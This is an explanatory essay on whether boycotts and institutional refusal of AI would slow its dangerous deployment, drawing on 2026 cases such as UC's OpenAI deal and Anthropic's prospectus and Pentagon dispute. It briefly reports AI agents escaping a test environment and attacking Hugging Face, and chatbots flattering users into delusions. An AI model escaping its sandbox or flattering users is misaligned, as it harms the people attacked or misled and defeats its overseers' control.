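# Would limiting demand for AI slow its dangerous deployment?

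## What limiting demand for AI means

Demand restraint means buying or using less artificial intelligence (AI), or none, in order to reduce its dangers. Examples include a person cancelling a chatbot subscription or a university declining a licence for its campuses for that reason. Supporters hope that AI companies with fewer customers will deploy fewer risky systems, build them more slowly, or take more care. People worried about AI disagree on whether this would happen. Some argue that AI does harm only because individuals, firms and institutions choose to use it. Others answer that investors, rivalry between developers, and government buyers drive the technology forward regardless of what ordinary customers do. A third group would keep buying AI but attach conditions.

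The University of California (UC) faced a decision of this kind in the autumn of 2026. *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that UC agreed in November to pay OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, $1.2 million a year. In return, students, faculty and staff on ten campuses get ChatGPT and a coding tool. Faculty leaders had asked UC in October to delay. Suppose UC had declined the deal altogether.

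OpenAI would have lost $1.2 million a year. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took in that much about every twenty minutes in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Most students would probably have kept using ChatGPT anyway. At California State University (Cal State), a separate system that does have a licence, about 84% of the students who answered the university's survey said they used ChatGPT. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reported that only about a quarter of those used the version the university pays for, while the vast majority used the free one.

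The refusal would not have affected some dangers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the week of the UC announcement over an incident in July. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on experimental models that no campus had bought. Still, a refusal by a university of that size would have been news, and legislators, investors and other universities could have read about it.

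### How AI reaches its users

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Deployment means using an AI system for real tasks, whether for customers or inside the company that built it. Deployment happens through several channels, and a refusal to buy or use AI that reduces deployment through one channel may have no effect on another.

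Most people know AI as a chatbot on a website or a phone. Anyone can use a free version, and subscribers pay for stronger models and higher limits. Individual plans reach $200 a month, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Institutions buy much the same product in bulk. UC's earlier contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. Under the new one, UC pays a flat fee for unlimited use of the basic models and buys credits for the advanced ones. Spread over hundreds of thousands of people, the fee comes to a few dollars per person each year, so OpenAI presumably values something besides the fee, perhaps sales of credits or graduates who will want ChatGPT at work.

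Businesses mostly pay for AI by usage. Their software sends text to a model and gets text back, and the developer bills them per token, a small unit of text, code or image. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales, and subscriptions add to it. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so a firm can be a customer of Anthropic without dealing with it directly.

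Other companies build AI into products that people already use for something else. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) lists search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, all of which people can keep using after they cancel ChatGPT. Refusing this AI means giving up the product or keeping an old version of it. Computer Weekly describes Windows users who do the latter by refusing to upgrade to Windows 11, which has AI embedded in it. Governments buy AI by contract, so the people whom a government system watches or assesses usually have no purchase to withhold.

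Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. CalMatters reports that several California campuses run Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek or American ones such as Llama and Gemma. The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a shared network to run open-weight models. A college that moves from ChatGPT to its own copy of Llama withholds money from OpenAI but may use just as much AI as before. Colleges also rarely switch completely. UC San Diego, which runs the most advanced of these university systems, offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same platform for people who need more.

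Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models for its own work, which can include building the next model. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, with AI improving AI in a closed loop. Internal deployment has no outside customers, so subscribers can't cancel it directly. They can only stop contributing to the revenue that helps pay for it.

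### Four forms of restraint

Private abstention is one person's decision to use less AI or none. A computer science student at San José State told NPR that she had come to use chatbots as "a crutch" in her coding and took this as a sign to stop. Artists abstain to keep their work and their working methods their own. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, treats abstention as both a way to regain personal agency and a part of collective resistance. Some people abstain even though their institution has already paid for AI. Cal State bought unlimited access from OpenAI for $17 million in 2025, but some of its students and faculty refuse to use it, as CalMatters reported in *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). Because the fee is flat, OpenAI loses no revenue when they abstain and saves the expense of answering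 their queries.

An organised boycott adds a public demand and a named target. QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign described in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026), asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a wider boycott in September. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues for a boycott on the grounds that the leading laboratories admit that what they are doing could be catastrophic, and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks.

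The distinction between abstaining and boycotting matters because a company that loses a subscriber cannot tell whether that person was protesting or simply lost interest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, makes a similar distinction between everyday resistance, in which people dodge or subvert a system, and contestation, in which they make explicit demands of someone who can be made to answer. Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher whom Computer Weekly interviewed, likewise holds that opting out for personal ethics or privacy does not challenge how AI is governed unless it is part of a broader effort to change that.

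Institutional refusal is a decision by a school, employer or public agency either not to pay for a tool or to forbid its members to use it. UC faculty asked only for a delay in paying. If a university only declines to pay, its students and staff can still use the free chatbot. Refusals can also be partial. The University of Colorado gave its staff ChatGPT on schedule in the spring of 2026 but, after protests, delayed access for students until 14 August, according to Denver7's *University of Colorado delaying ChatGPT student access after pushback*. Universities do sometimes drop a supplier for good. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew with Turnitin. But Turnitin sells a plagiarism checker, which a university can replace without asking its students to give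 anything up.

Conditional buying means purchasing AI only from suppliers that meet stated safety or conduct terms. In Colorado, a draft resolution before the Boulder Faculty Assembly combined it with refusal, asking the university to postpone ChatGPT and to put it under the data rules that already applied to Microsoft's Copilot. The Assembly tabled the resolution, but its April minutes (Boulder Faculty Assembly, 2026) record a contract amendment that met one of the faculty's major concerns and left others unresolved. CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) also says that OpenAI must inform and consult the university when anyone requests the university's data, unless the law forbids it. These terms protect the buyer, whereas a more ambitious term, such as a duty to test new models before release, would protect people outside the contract.

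Limiting supply is different because it would constrain a developer however many people wanted its product. Examples include export controls on chips, a licence required to train a large model, and a town's vote against a data centre. *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, a column in TechCentral.ie, describes chips as the real chokepoint because a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes a crucial machine for the most advanced ones. Protests by a developer's own staff also limit supply. Pi and colleagues cite the Google employees whose protests halted the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme, although the military was still willing to buy.

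A person can favour limits on the supply of AI without limiting their own use. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* quotes a Reddit commenter responding to the head of a data company, who had remarked that people who oppose data centres use AI themselves. The commenter said they used three AI tools regularly and "would welcome their destruction". These positions are consistent if the commenter thinks that quitting alone would change nothing.

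### How a purchase could affect danger

Limiting demand could affect AI developers through four routes, the most obvious of which is money. Customers' payments help to cover compute, the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time, so a large withdrawal would quickly reduce its sales. It would take much longer to limit what the company could spend, because Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. The effect also depends on how customers pay. Under metered pricing, customers pay less when they use AI less, but a university on a flat fee pays the same even if half its students stop using it.

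Besides bringing in revenue, users can help a developer improve its models through what they type into a chatbot. Refusing a licence can give the developer more of this data. UC's chief information officer told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI will not use UC members' data to improve its technology, but that free AI services do use much of the data people enter for this purpose. If UC had declined the licence and its students had switched to free accounts, OpenAI would have received less money from UC and quite possibly more data. EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI* reports that two Cal State professors made a related argument for their own university's licence. They said that without it, some students would have to fall back on the free version, and personal and research data would be less secure.

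Most directly, a purchase puts people in contact with a system that may harm them. Critics at Cal State pointed to lawsuits which claim that ChatGPT has led users to suicide or psychological harm. Abstaining protects people from the harms of using a system, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real-world incidents, finds that many of the harms affect people who do not interact with the system. For example, someone can use the software to put another person's face into a fake intimate image, even if that person has never used it.

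The remaining route is the signal that a purchase sends to investors, politicians and other buyers. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, told EdSource that by handing out ChatGPT the university implies that it is "fine and safe to use". KALW's *UC's agreement with OpenAI prompts faculty concerns over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that no one at UC has to use the tool, but faculty leaders worry that the agreement will encourage students to do so before the university has ethical guidelines. Universities know that others notice these deals. A Cal State planning document that NPR obtained called the partnership with OpenAI a "huge branding" opportunity. A refusal could send the opposite signal, but only if the buyer says publicly what it is refusing and why. UC is a small buyer relative to the industry's revenue, so the signal it sends probably matters more than the money.

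### What would count as success

Dangerous deployment here means putting into use a system that carries a serious risk of harm to its users or anyone else. Demand restraint slows it if such deployment happens later, on a smaller scale or with less risk than it would have without the restraint. Last year's level is the wrong baseline because AI use is growing so quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and with growth like that, a boycott could have a real effect even while every total kept rising. The measure also has to cover all suppliers, because someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude lowers OpenAI's figures but may use as much AI as before, a problem usually called leakage.

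Three different results could satisfy the definition, and each calls for its own evidence.

- **Fewer people exposed now.** This is the easiest to observe. Colorado's students got official access four and a half months after the staff did. The true reduction in use was surely smaller than the delay suggests, since nothing in it stopped students from opening the free version.
- **Slower growth of capabilities.** The test is whether the best models reach a given level of ability later than they otherwise would. It may take years to see, and tracing a delay back to buyers would be hard when so much else affects the pace.
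- **Safer conduct by developers.** A developer might test more before release, hold a model back, admit outside inspectors or accept stricter contract terms. One then has to show that buyers caused the change. In November 2026 OpenAI had a lawsuit from the state of California to think about as well as a letter from UC's professors.

Less exposure to AI, slower growth in capabilities and safer conduct by AI companies can each happen without the others. A school that bans chatbots exposes fewer pupils to AI but doesn't delay the next model. If a boycott scared investors into spending less on training, capabilities might grow more slowly while today's users carried on as before. Safer conduct can even lead more people to use AI, because it removes a reason to avoid it. UC's president, for example, defended the purchase to faculty leaders, citing stronger data protection as one reason to give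 everyone ChatGPT.

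## The case that refusing AI would reduce its dangers

People who favour limiting demand for AI expect different things from it. Some hope to keep AI out of places where it would do harm, while Gary Marcus hopes to change how AI companies behave. Others worry that AI will be hard to restrain once society depends on it, and many academics who refuse AI mainly want to protect teaching and research. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

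### Harm at the point of use

The case for refusing AI starts from the view that its benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. In their account, a better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it and people decide to use the product. They expect adoption to take decades.

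Neither author calls for a boycott. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, advises policymakers to promote the spread of AI and to make society more resilient to its risks. But someone who does want people to refuse AI can build on their premise:

1. AI does harm mainly when someone puts it to use.
2. Putting it to use takes a decision by a person or an organisation, and organisations decide slowly.
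3. Whoever makes the decision can refuse, or wait.
4. So refusing a dangerous use prevents the harm, however capable the model is.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the organisations still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check. A tool sold to hospitals by the health software company Epic shows why checking matters. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected the doctors' own diagnoses. A hospital that turned the tool down would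 have spared its doctors many false alarms, even if no other hospital did the same.

Adoption is slow in ordinary work too, by their figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is more than two years old, and the share is surely higher now, given the growth in AI revenue since then. Slow adoption helps the case for refusal by giving buyers time to think, but it also means that some of the harm a refusal appears to prevent would not have happened for years anyway.

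The argument depends on its first premise, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves qualify. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. If a criminal uses a model to find holes in a hospital's software, the hospital is no safer for having bought no AI. They propose more defence through better patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse at the point where people apply a model. Supporters of refusal would also act at that point, by buying less AI, but these defences require someone to take additional action.

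Markets can reward safety when people can tell who caused a harm and make them pay for it, as in aviation. This condition was missing in social media and may often be missing for buyers of AI, who may not even know which harms to look for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the delusions that some users developed with flattering chatbots. Meanwhile, AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted. A buyer who had refused only the uses that looked dangerous in advance might well have refused the wrong ones. That is a reason to wait and see how a product works out for others, although waiting only helps if others go first.

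### Taking away money and approval

Marcus published his call for a boycott on 9 September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, do what people want. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but he fears lesser catastrophes, such as AI-generated pathogens, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

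Put as premises, the case for a boycott runs:

1. Frontier developers are building systems that they admit could be catastrophic, and they have no serious plan for the risks.
2. The government won't make them stop.
3. Developers need customers' money and the public's acceptance.
4. A boycott can take away enough of either to make them change course.

Marcus devotes much of his argument to the first two premises. He testified to the US Senate in 2023 and came away optimistic, but he complains that nothing substantial has come to a vote since, and he thinks the White House is too close to OpenAI. So he leans towards a boycott as "a last but possibly necessary resort". All this gives people a reason to act, but whether they should boycott depends on the fourth premise. A reader could accept everything Marcus writes about the laboratories and still doubt that cancelled subscriptions would change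 their behaviour.

The forum post *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, written when ChatGPT was new, goes into more detail about how a boycott of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) might work. It compares such a boycott to veganism. One vegan makes no visible difference to the meat market, but the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020, and sales of plant-based products nearly doubled in the last two of those years. The post adds that people who worry about AI also tend to try new technology early, so developers might miss them more than their numbers suggest. A visible boycott could also bring bad press. When artists posted protests against AI-generated images on the art site ArtStation, the site took them down and got even more bad publicity.

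The post's most interesting argument is that as long as few PhD applicants use a chatbot to improve their proposals, committees won't come to expect that standard, and an applicant who abstains loses little. The author wanted people to hold off using AI, or at least use it as little as possible, to delay these expectations. That was a reasonable hope at the time. Now that most students seem to use ChatGPT, as at Cal State, it is largely too late in universities, though perhaps not in trades that have only just started to use AI. The author also conceded that a boycott might need more time than there is, but thought people should try anyway because there was "not much to lose (yet)", though they have more to lose today.

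Marcus wants the boycott to be temporary, and he opposes a permanent ban on AI, or even on superintelligence. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust, and to stop giving it access to the internet. The boycott could end when there are better answers "both technically and politically", including systems that follow instructions reliably and consistently. Such broad conditions could cause trouble in practice, because a boycott gives a company a reason to change only if the change will bring its customers back. OpenAI would want to know how reliable its systems must be and who decides.

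Marcus also expects the objection that if Americans stop paying American developers, Chinese ones may overtake them. He answers that "it is time to make a deal with China", and adds a point from the journalist Derek Thompson that a laboratory which builds something dangerous because China will build it anyway had better be very sure that China will. Thompson's point is a good one, but only governments can make such a deal, and Marcus turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in his. His answer holds up if a boycott would frighten politicians into negotiating, but not if it would only cost OpenAI money.

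### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists fifteen changes that could leave governments unable to restrain AI development, even if they later wanted to. Most are technical, such as AI chips spreading too widely for anyone to track, but one is society's dependence on AI.

As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most obvious drawbacks of restraint will grow, although Barnett thinks the risks of carrying on would probably outweigh them. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Voters may become attached to AI companions, or credit AI with medical advances, and object to limits, though Barnett allows that job losses and misuse could lead them to support limits instead. He considers dependence difficult to reverse and expects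 it to reinforce itself by increasing the influence of AI companies, which in turn increases dependence and public support.

It's a short step from here to an argument for buying less:

1. Governments may one day need to restrain AI.
2. The more people depend on it, the more restraint will cost and the more they will resist it.
3. Buyers who hold back now keep that dependence lower than it would otherwise be.

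This is in some ways the most robust argument for refusal, because it doesn't require today's AI to be dangerous or OpenAI to notice the lost revenue. It does need the third premise, which is not Barnett's. He proposes that governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, and he doesn't ask buyers to refuse anything. He would prefer people to keep using existing models, because that makes restraint easier.

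His proposal also shows where the argument is weak. Suppose a firm relies on today's Claude to process its invoices. A ban on training larger models would not hurt that firm at first, so its dependence gives it little reason to oppose the ban. Dependence becomes an obstacle if firms and investors have staked money on future models, or if someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous one. In the second case, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, and people who rely on AI every day would be affected immediately. A buyer worried about dependence can take a milder step than refusing AI, such as making sure that staff can still do the work by hand.

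According to a historical argument in a publication from Harvard's Ash Center, criticism early in a technology's life opens a "small and sometimes unlikely" window in which people can reject it, wholly or in part, before it becomes entrenched. If that is right, refusing AI achieves more in places that have not yet reorganised themselves around it.

### Labour, learning and democracy

Some critics would think AI worth refusing even if that had no effect on developers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), treat "AI" as largely a marketing term for several kinds of automation. In their view, a chatbot threatens a job mainly because a manager believes it can do the job. The manager then cuts staff, or keeps a few on worse terms to correct the chatbot's output. Bender and Hanna urge people to ask hard questions about purchases of AI, refuse them, and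 make fun of the hype.

Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) focuses more on the state. He argues that systems that sort and score people, in welfare or policing for example, can exclude those who are already badly off while making the exclusion look like neutral calculation. Since a benefits claimant can't protect herself by abstaining from AI, McQuillan proposes that councils of workers and affected people decide together which technologies to accept. His argument depends on these groups having or winning the power to say no.

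The best-known statement of this case in universities is *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, by Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025). They group AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media as products that people adopted uncritically or had no choice about, and they write that scientists now regret their own part in this. An earlier *Open Letter* (2025) called on Dutch universities to reconsider any direct financial relationships with AI companies. In a Radboud University statement about the paper, a researcher rejects the idea that universities must adapt to AI or be left behind, arguing that their role is to foster critical thinking.

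Their argument, in outline:

1. Universities exist so that people can learn to think and to do research.
2. People who hand this work to AI learn less, even when the result looks good.
3. A university that declines to promote AI will therefore protect what it exists for.

*The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) makes a similar argument about research. It argues that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans, so science carried on by machines without people would lose its purpose. The paper calls for a debate between scientists and humanists, which is much milder than refusing AI.

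Opponents attack the second premise. Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), a blog post written with ChatGPT, objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. The blogger argues that AI, used properly, can speed up learning and sharpen critical thinking. The distinction between critical and uncritical use is fair, but it is more useful to an individual than to a university, because a licence for hundreds of thousands of people covers both. A university that accepted the blogger's point would still have to work out how to get critical use without too much uncritical use.

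### Too capable or too unreliable

Supporters of refusal disagree about what makes AI dangerous in the first place. Marcus insists that the problem is not that machines are "too smart" but that they are too unreliable, and that people are giving them power anyway. Barnett worries about capability. The models he wants governments to prevent are ones that could cause a catastrophe, could be modified to cause one, or could help to build such a model. Bender and Hanna think that talk of immensely powerful AI is itself part of the sales pitch. (Marcus half agrees, and allows that some of the laboratories' warnings may be marketing.)

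July's attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both Marcus and Barnett. OpenAI's agents did something OpenAI had not intended, which is a failure of reliability, but they also needed considerable skill to do it. A less capable agent that ignored its limits would have done much less damage. Marcus might welcome a highly capable and perfectly obedient model as close to what he has been asking for, but Barnett would still have to worry, because someone could order it to design a biological weapon or build its own successor.

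This affects what people should refuse. On Marcus's view, search engines and route planners are fine because they run on older kinds of AI that don't hack websites on their own. Someone who shares Barnett's worry could use an old, weak chatbot and avoid paying for the newest one. McQuillan might object to even a simple, predictable scoring formula if a welfare office used it to cut off people's benefits. All of them could join the same boycott this year, but they would probably split as soon as OpenAI released a more reliable model.

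Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Barnett about timing. They expect change to take decades, which would let buyers learn from each other's mistakes. Barnett thinks the world could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing, so he wants governments to act before the evidence is clear.

In *The growing AI backlash*, Marcus calls generative AI a net negative for society outside coding and a handful of other uses, which suggests that programmers should keep using it. But a programmer's subscription pays OpenAI just as anyone else's does. A boycott that exempted coding would therefore lose some of its leverage, while including coding would mean asking people to give up a use that Marcus thinks is worth having.

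### What refusal gives up

Several readers of the forum post objected that refusing AI also means giving up any good it does, and that the people most likely to refuse are the careful ones. One predicted that boycotters would become "irrelevant Luddites", much as people who left social media for good reasons weakened their own side by leaving. Another guessed that at most 1% to 10% of people would take part, and that those who did would be worse placed to work on AI safety. This reader thought veganism was a poor comparison because being vegan makes hardly any well-paid jobs harder to get.

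*Why not just boycott LLMs?* anticipates some of these objections. It warns against motivated reasoning, since people who say they need AI for important work may just find it exciting or convenient. It also asks people to be pragmatic and to cut down if they can't stop. This advice seems the best general reply, because refusal doesn't have to be total. A person can give up the uses that carry the most risk or bring the least benefit and keep the rest.

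The worry about less careful users confuses giving them AI with putting careful people at a disadvantage. If a professor stops using ChatGPT, a fraudster who writes phishing emails with it gains nothing, since he already had it, and to that extent abstaining doesn't hand AI over to anyone. But abstaining can leave careful people behind, and the clearest example is security. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how programs that were free for anyone to use became better than humans at finding software flaws years ago. Defenders came to rely on these programs and had an advantage with them, because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A hospital that refused such AI tools on principle would leave the flaws in its software for attackers to find. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to their original essay, makes the same point about countries and warns against slowing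 defence while adversaries speed up attack.

The objection to refusing AI is strong when an attacker will use it regardless, but much weaker when there is no attacker. A student who writes her own essay doesn't endanger anyone, although she may get a lower mark than a classmate who used AI. People who refuse AI can still seek influence by arguing about it in public, as Guest and colleagues do. But they could quickly come to know less about the systems they criticise, because the field changes every few months.

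## The case that suppliers, rivals and states decide regardless

Many people who worry about AI think customers have little influence over how quickly it advances. In their view, developers keep going because they fear losing to each other, governments want AI for their armed forces and economies, and a company's own managers decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. If this view is right, a boycott could persuade millions of people to cancel their subscriptions without slowing dangerous deployment much.

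### Rivalry between developers

If Anthropic decided that the next version of Claude was too risky to build, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and one of those companies might soon build something just as risky. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave roughly this reason in February 2026, when the company weakened its promise to pause.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic replaced a hard stop with a rule that it will pause only if it is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. Kaplan told TIME that if Anthropic paused alone while less careful laboratories carried on, the world would be no safer. Memorandum finds this coherent but points out that everyone in every arms race has reasoned the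 same way. If OpenAI and Google adopted the new rule too, and the three companies were roughly level, each could say that it wasn't in the lead, and none of them would have to stop.

Anthropic described the commercial pressure to keep releasing models in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have only models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. It also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. In an earlier draft, described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote more explicitly that it needs a continuous, overlapping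 series of releases to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. By its own count, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety in a sample week in July.

Developers are also racing to automate their research. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic on "compute multipliers", improvements that let it get more out of the same chips. Anthropic says that competitors find these hard to copy and that each one adds to the effect of earlier ones. It expects Claude to eventually discover them entirely by itself. The first company to automate this work could turn a small lead into a large one, but it could also stop understanding what it was building. CBS News' *Anthropic's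 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's admission that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that flaws could pass from one model to the next in ways that are hard to detect.

A warning about competitors in a prospectus doesn't prove that competitors drive Anthropic's decisions, because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The revenue figure is harder to dismiss because it reflects what customers have already paid for.

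Anthropic has taken the same position outside the prospectus. In June two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also wants some way to check that competitors are complying, according to To Vima. By thezvi's account, its position in October was still much the same. Anthropic will let in outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but it will slow down only along with the rest of the industry. A boycott of Anthropic alone would not meet that condition.

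The best reply is that much of this rivalry is for customers, so their choices affect it. For example, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to quality, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, after a much larger cut by OpenAI in July. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models rose from 13% in April to over half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there.

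Individual users matter to Anthropic even if they pay little. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like using Claude on their own go on to push for it at work. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription might therefore cost the company much more than $20 a month, at least if their employer listens to them about software.

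So customers can change a developer's sales within a few months, but it is more doubtful that they can slow the race, because so far they have mostly rewarded newer and cheaper models. A boycott that moves people from ChatGPT to Claude gives OpenAI a reason to hurry and Anthropic the money to keep up. Buyers would weaken the race more by making speed less profitable. If large firms waited six months before adopting any new model, a developer would gain much less by releasing first and could spend some of that time on testing. It would still want to automate its research before its rivals did, which requires funding from some source but not customers for each new model.

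### Governments as buyers

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got contracts with the same maximum value that summer. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini.

These contracts are large for almost anyone except a frontier developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, it would have been about 1.5% of that revenue. For Anthropic, which was smaller then, it would have been about 4%. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $16.8 billion in three months, a rate at which it earned the full value of its Pentagon contract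 in a little over a day. Secret contracts and purchases by other agencies would add something, but they would have to be many times larger than these contracts to rival what businesses pay.

If governments drive AI development, they probably don't do it by spending on chatbots. But they have powers that no other customer has, and the US government used several of them against Anthropic in 2026.

In the dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth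 announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network, and some ChatGPT users cancelled in protest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the deal included the same core limits that Anthropic had asked for: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He also said the department already reflects these principles in law and policy, which may explain why it accepted from OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. If the limits only restate what the law requires, they take little away from "all lawful purposes".

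Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won in California on 27 August. The judge found one designation invalid and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against the company for speaking out. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

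The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest, because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person", so the Washington court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had told the government that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that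 this law too required malicious intent.

Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, but the exclusion was still in force in mid-November. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) concludes that the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose limits on their technology conflict with its operational needs. Developers that hope for defence work therefore have a reason to ask for fewer limits, while ordinary customers who want strict limits have no comparable way to punish a company for leaving them out.

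This episode strongly supports the view that states get the AI they want. Anthropic held back a product for ethical reasons, and within hours its rival agreed to supply one. A boycott by private customers would be even less likely to keep AI from a government, because the government doesn't need those customers' cooperation.

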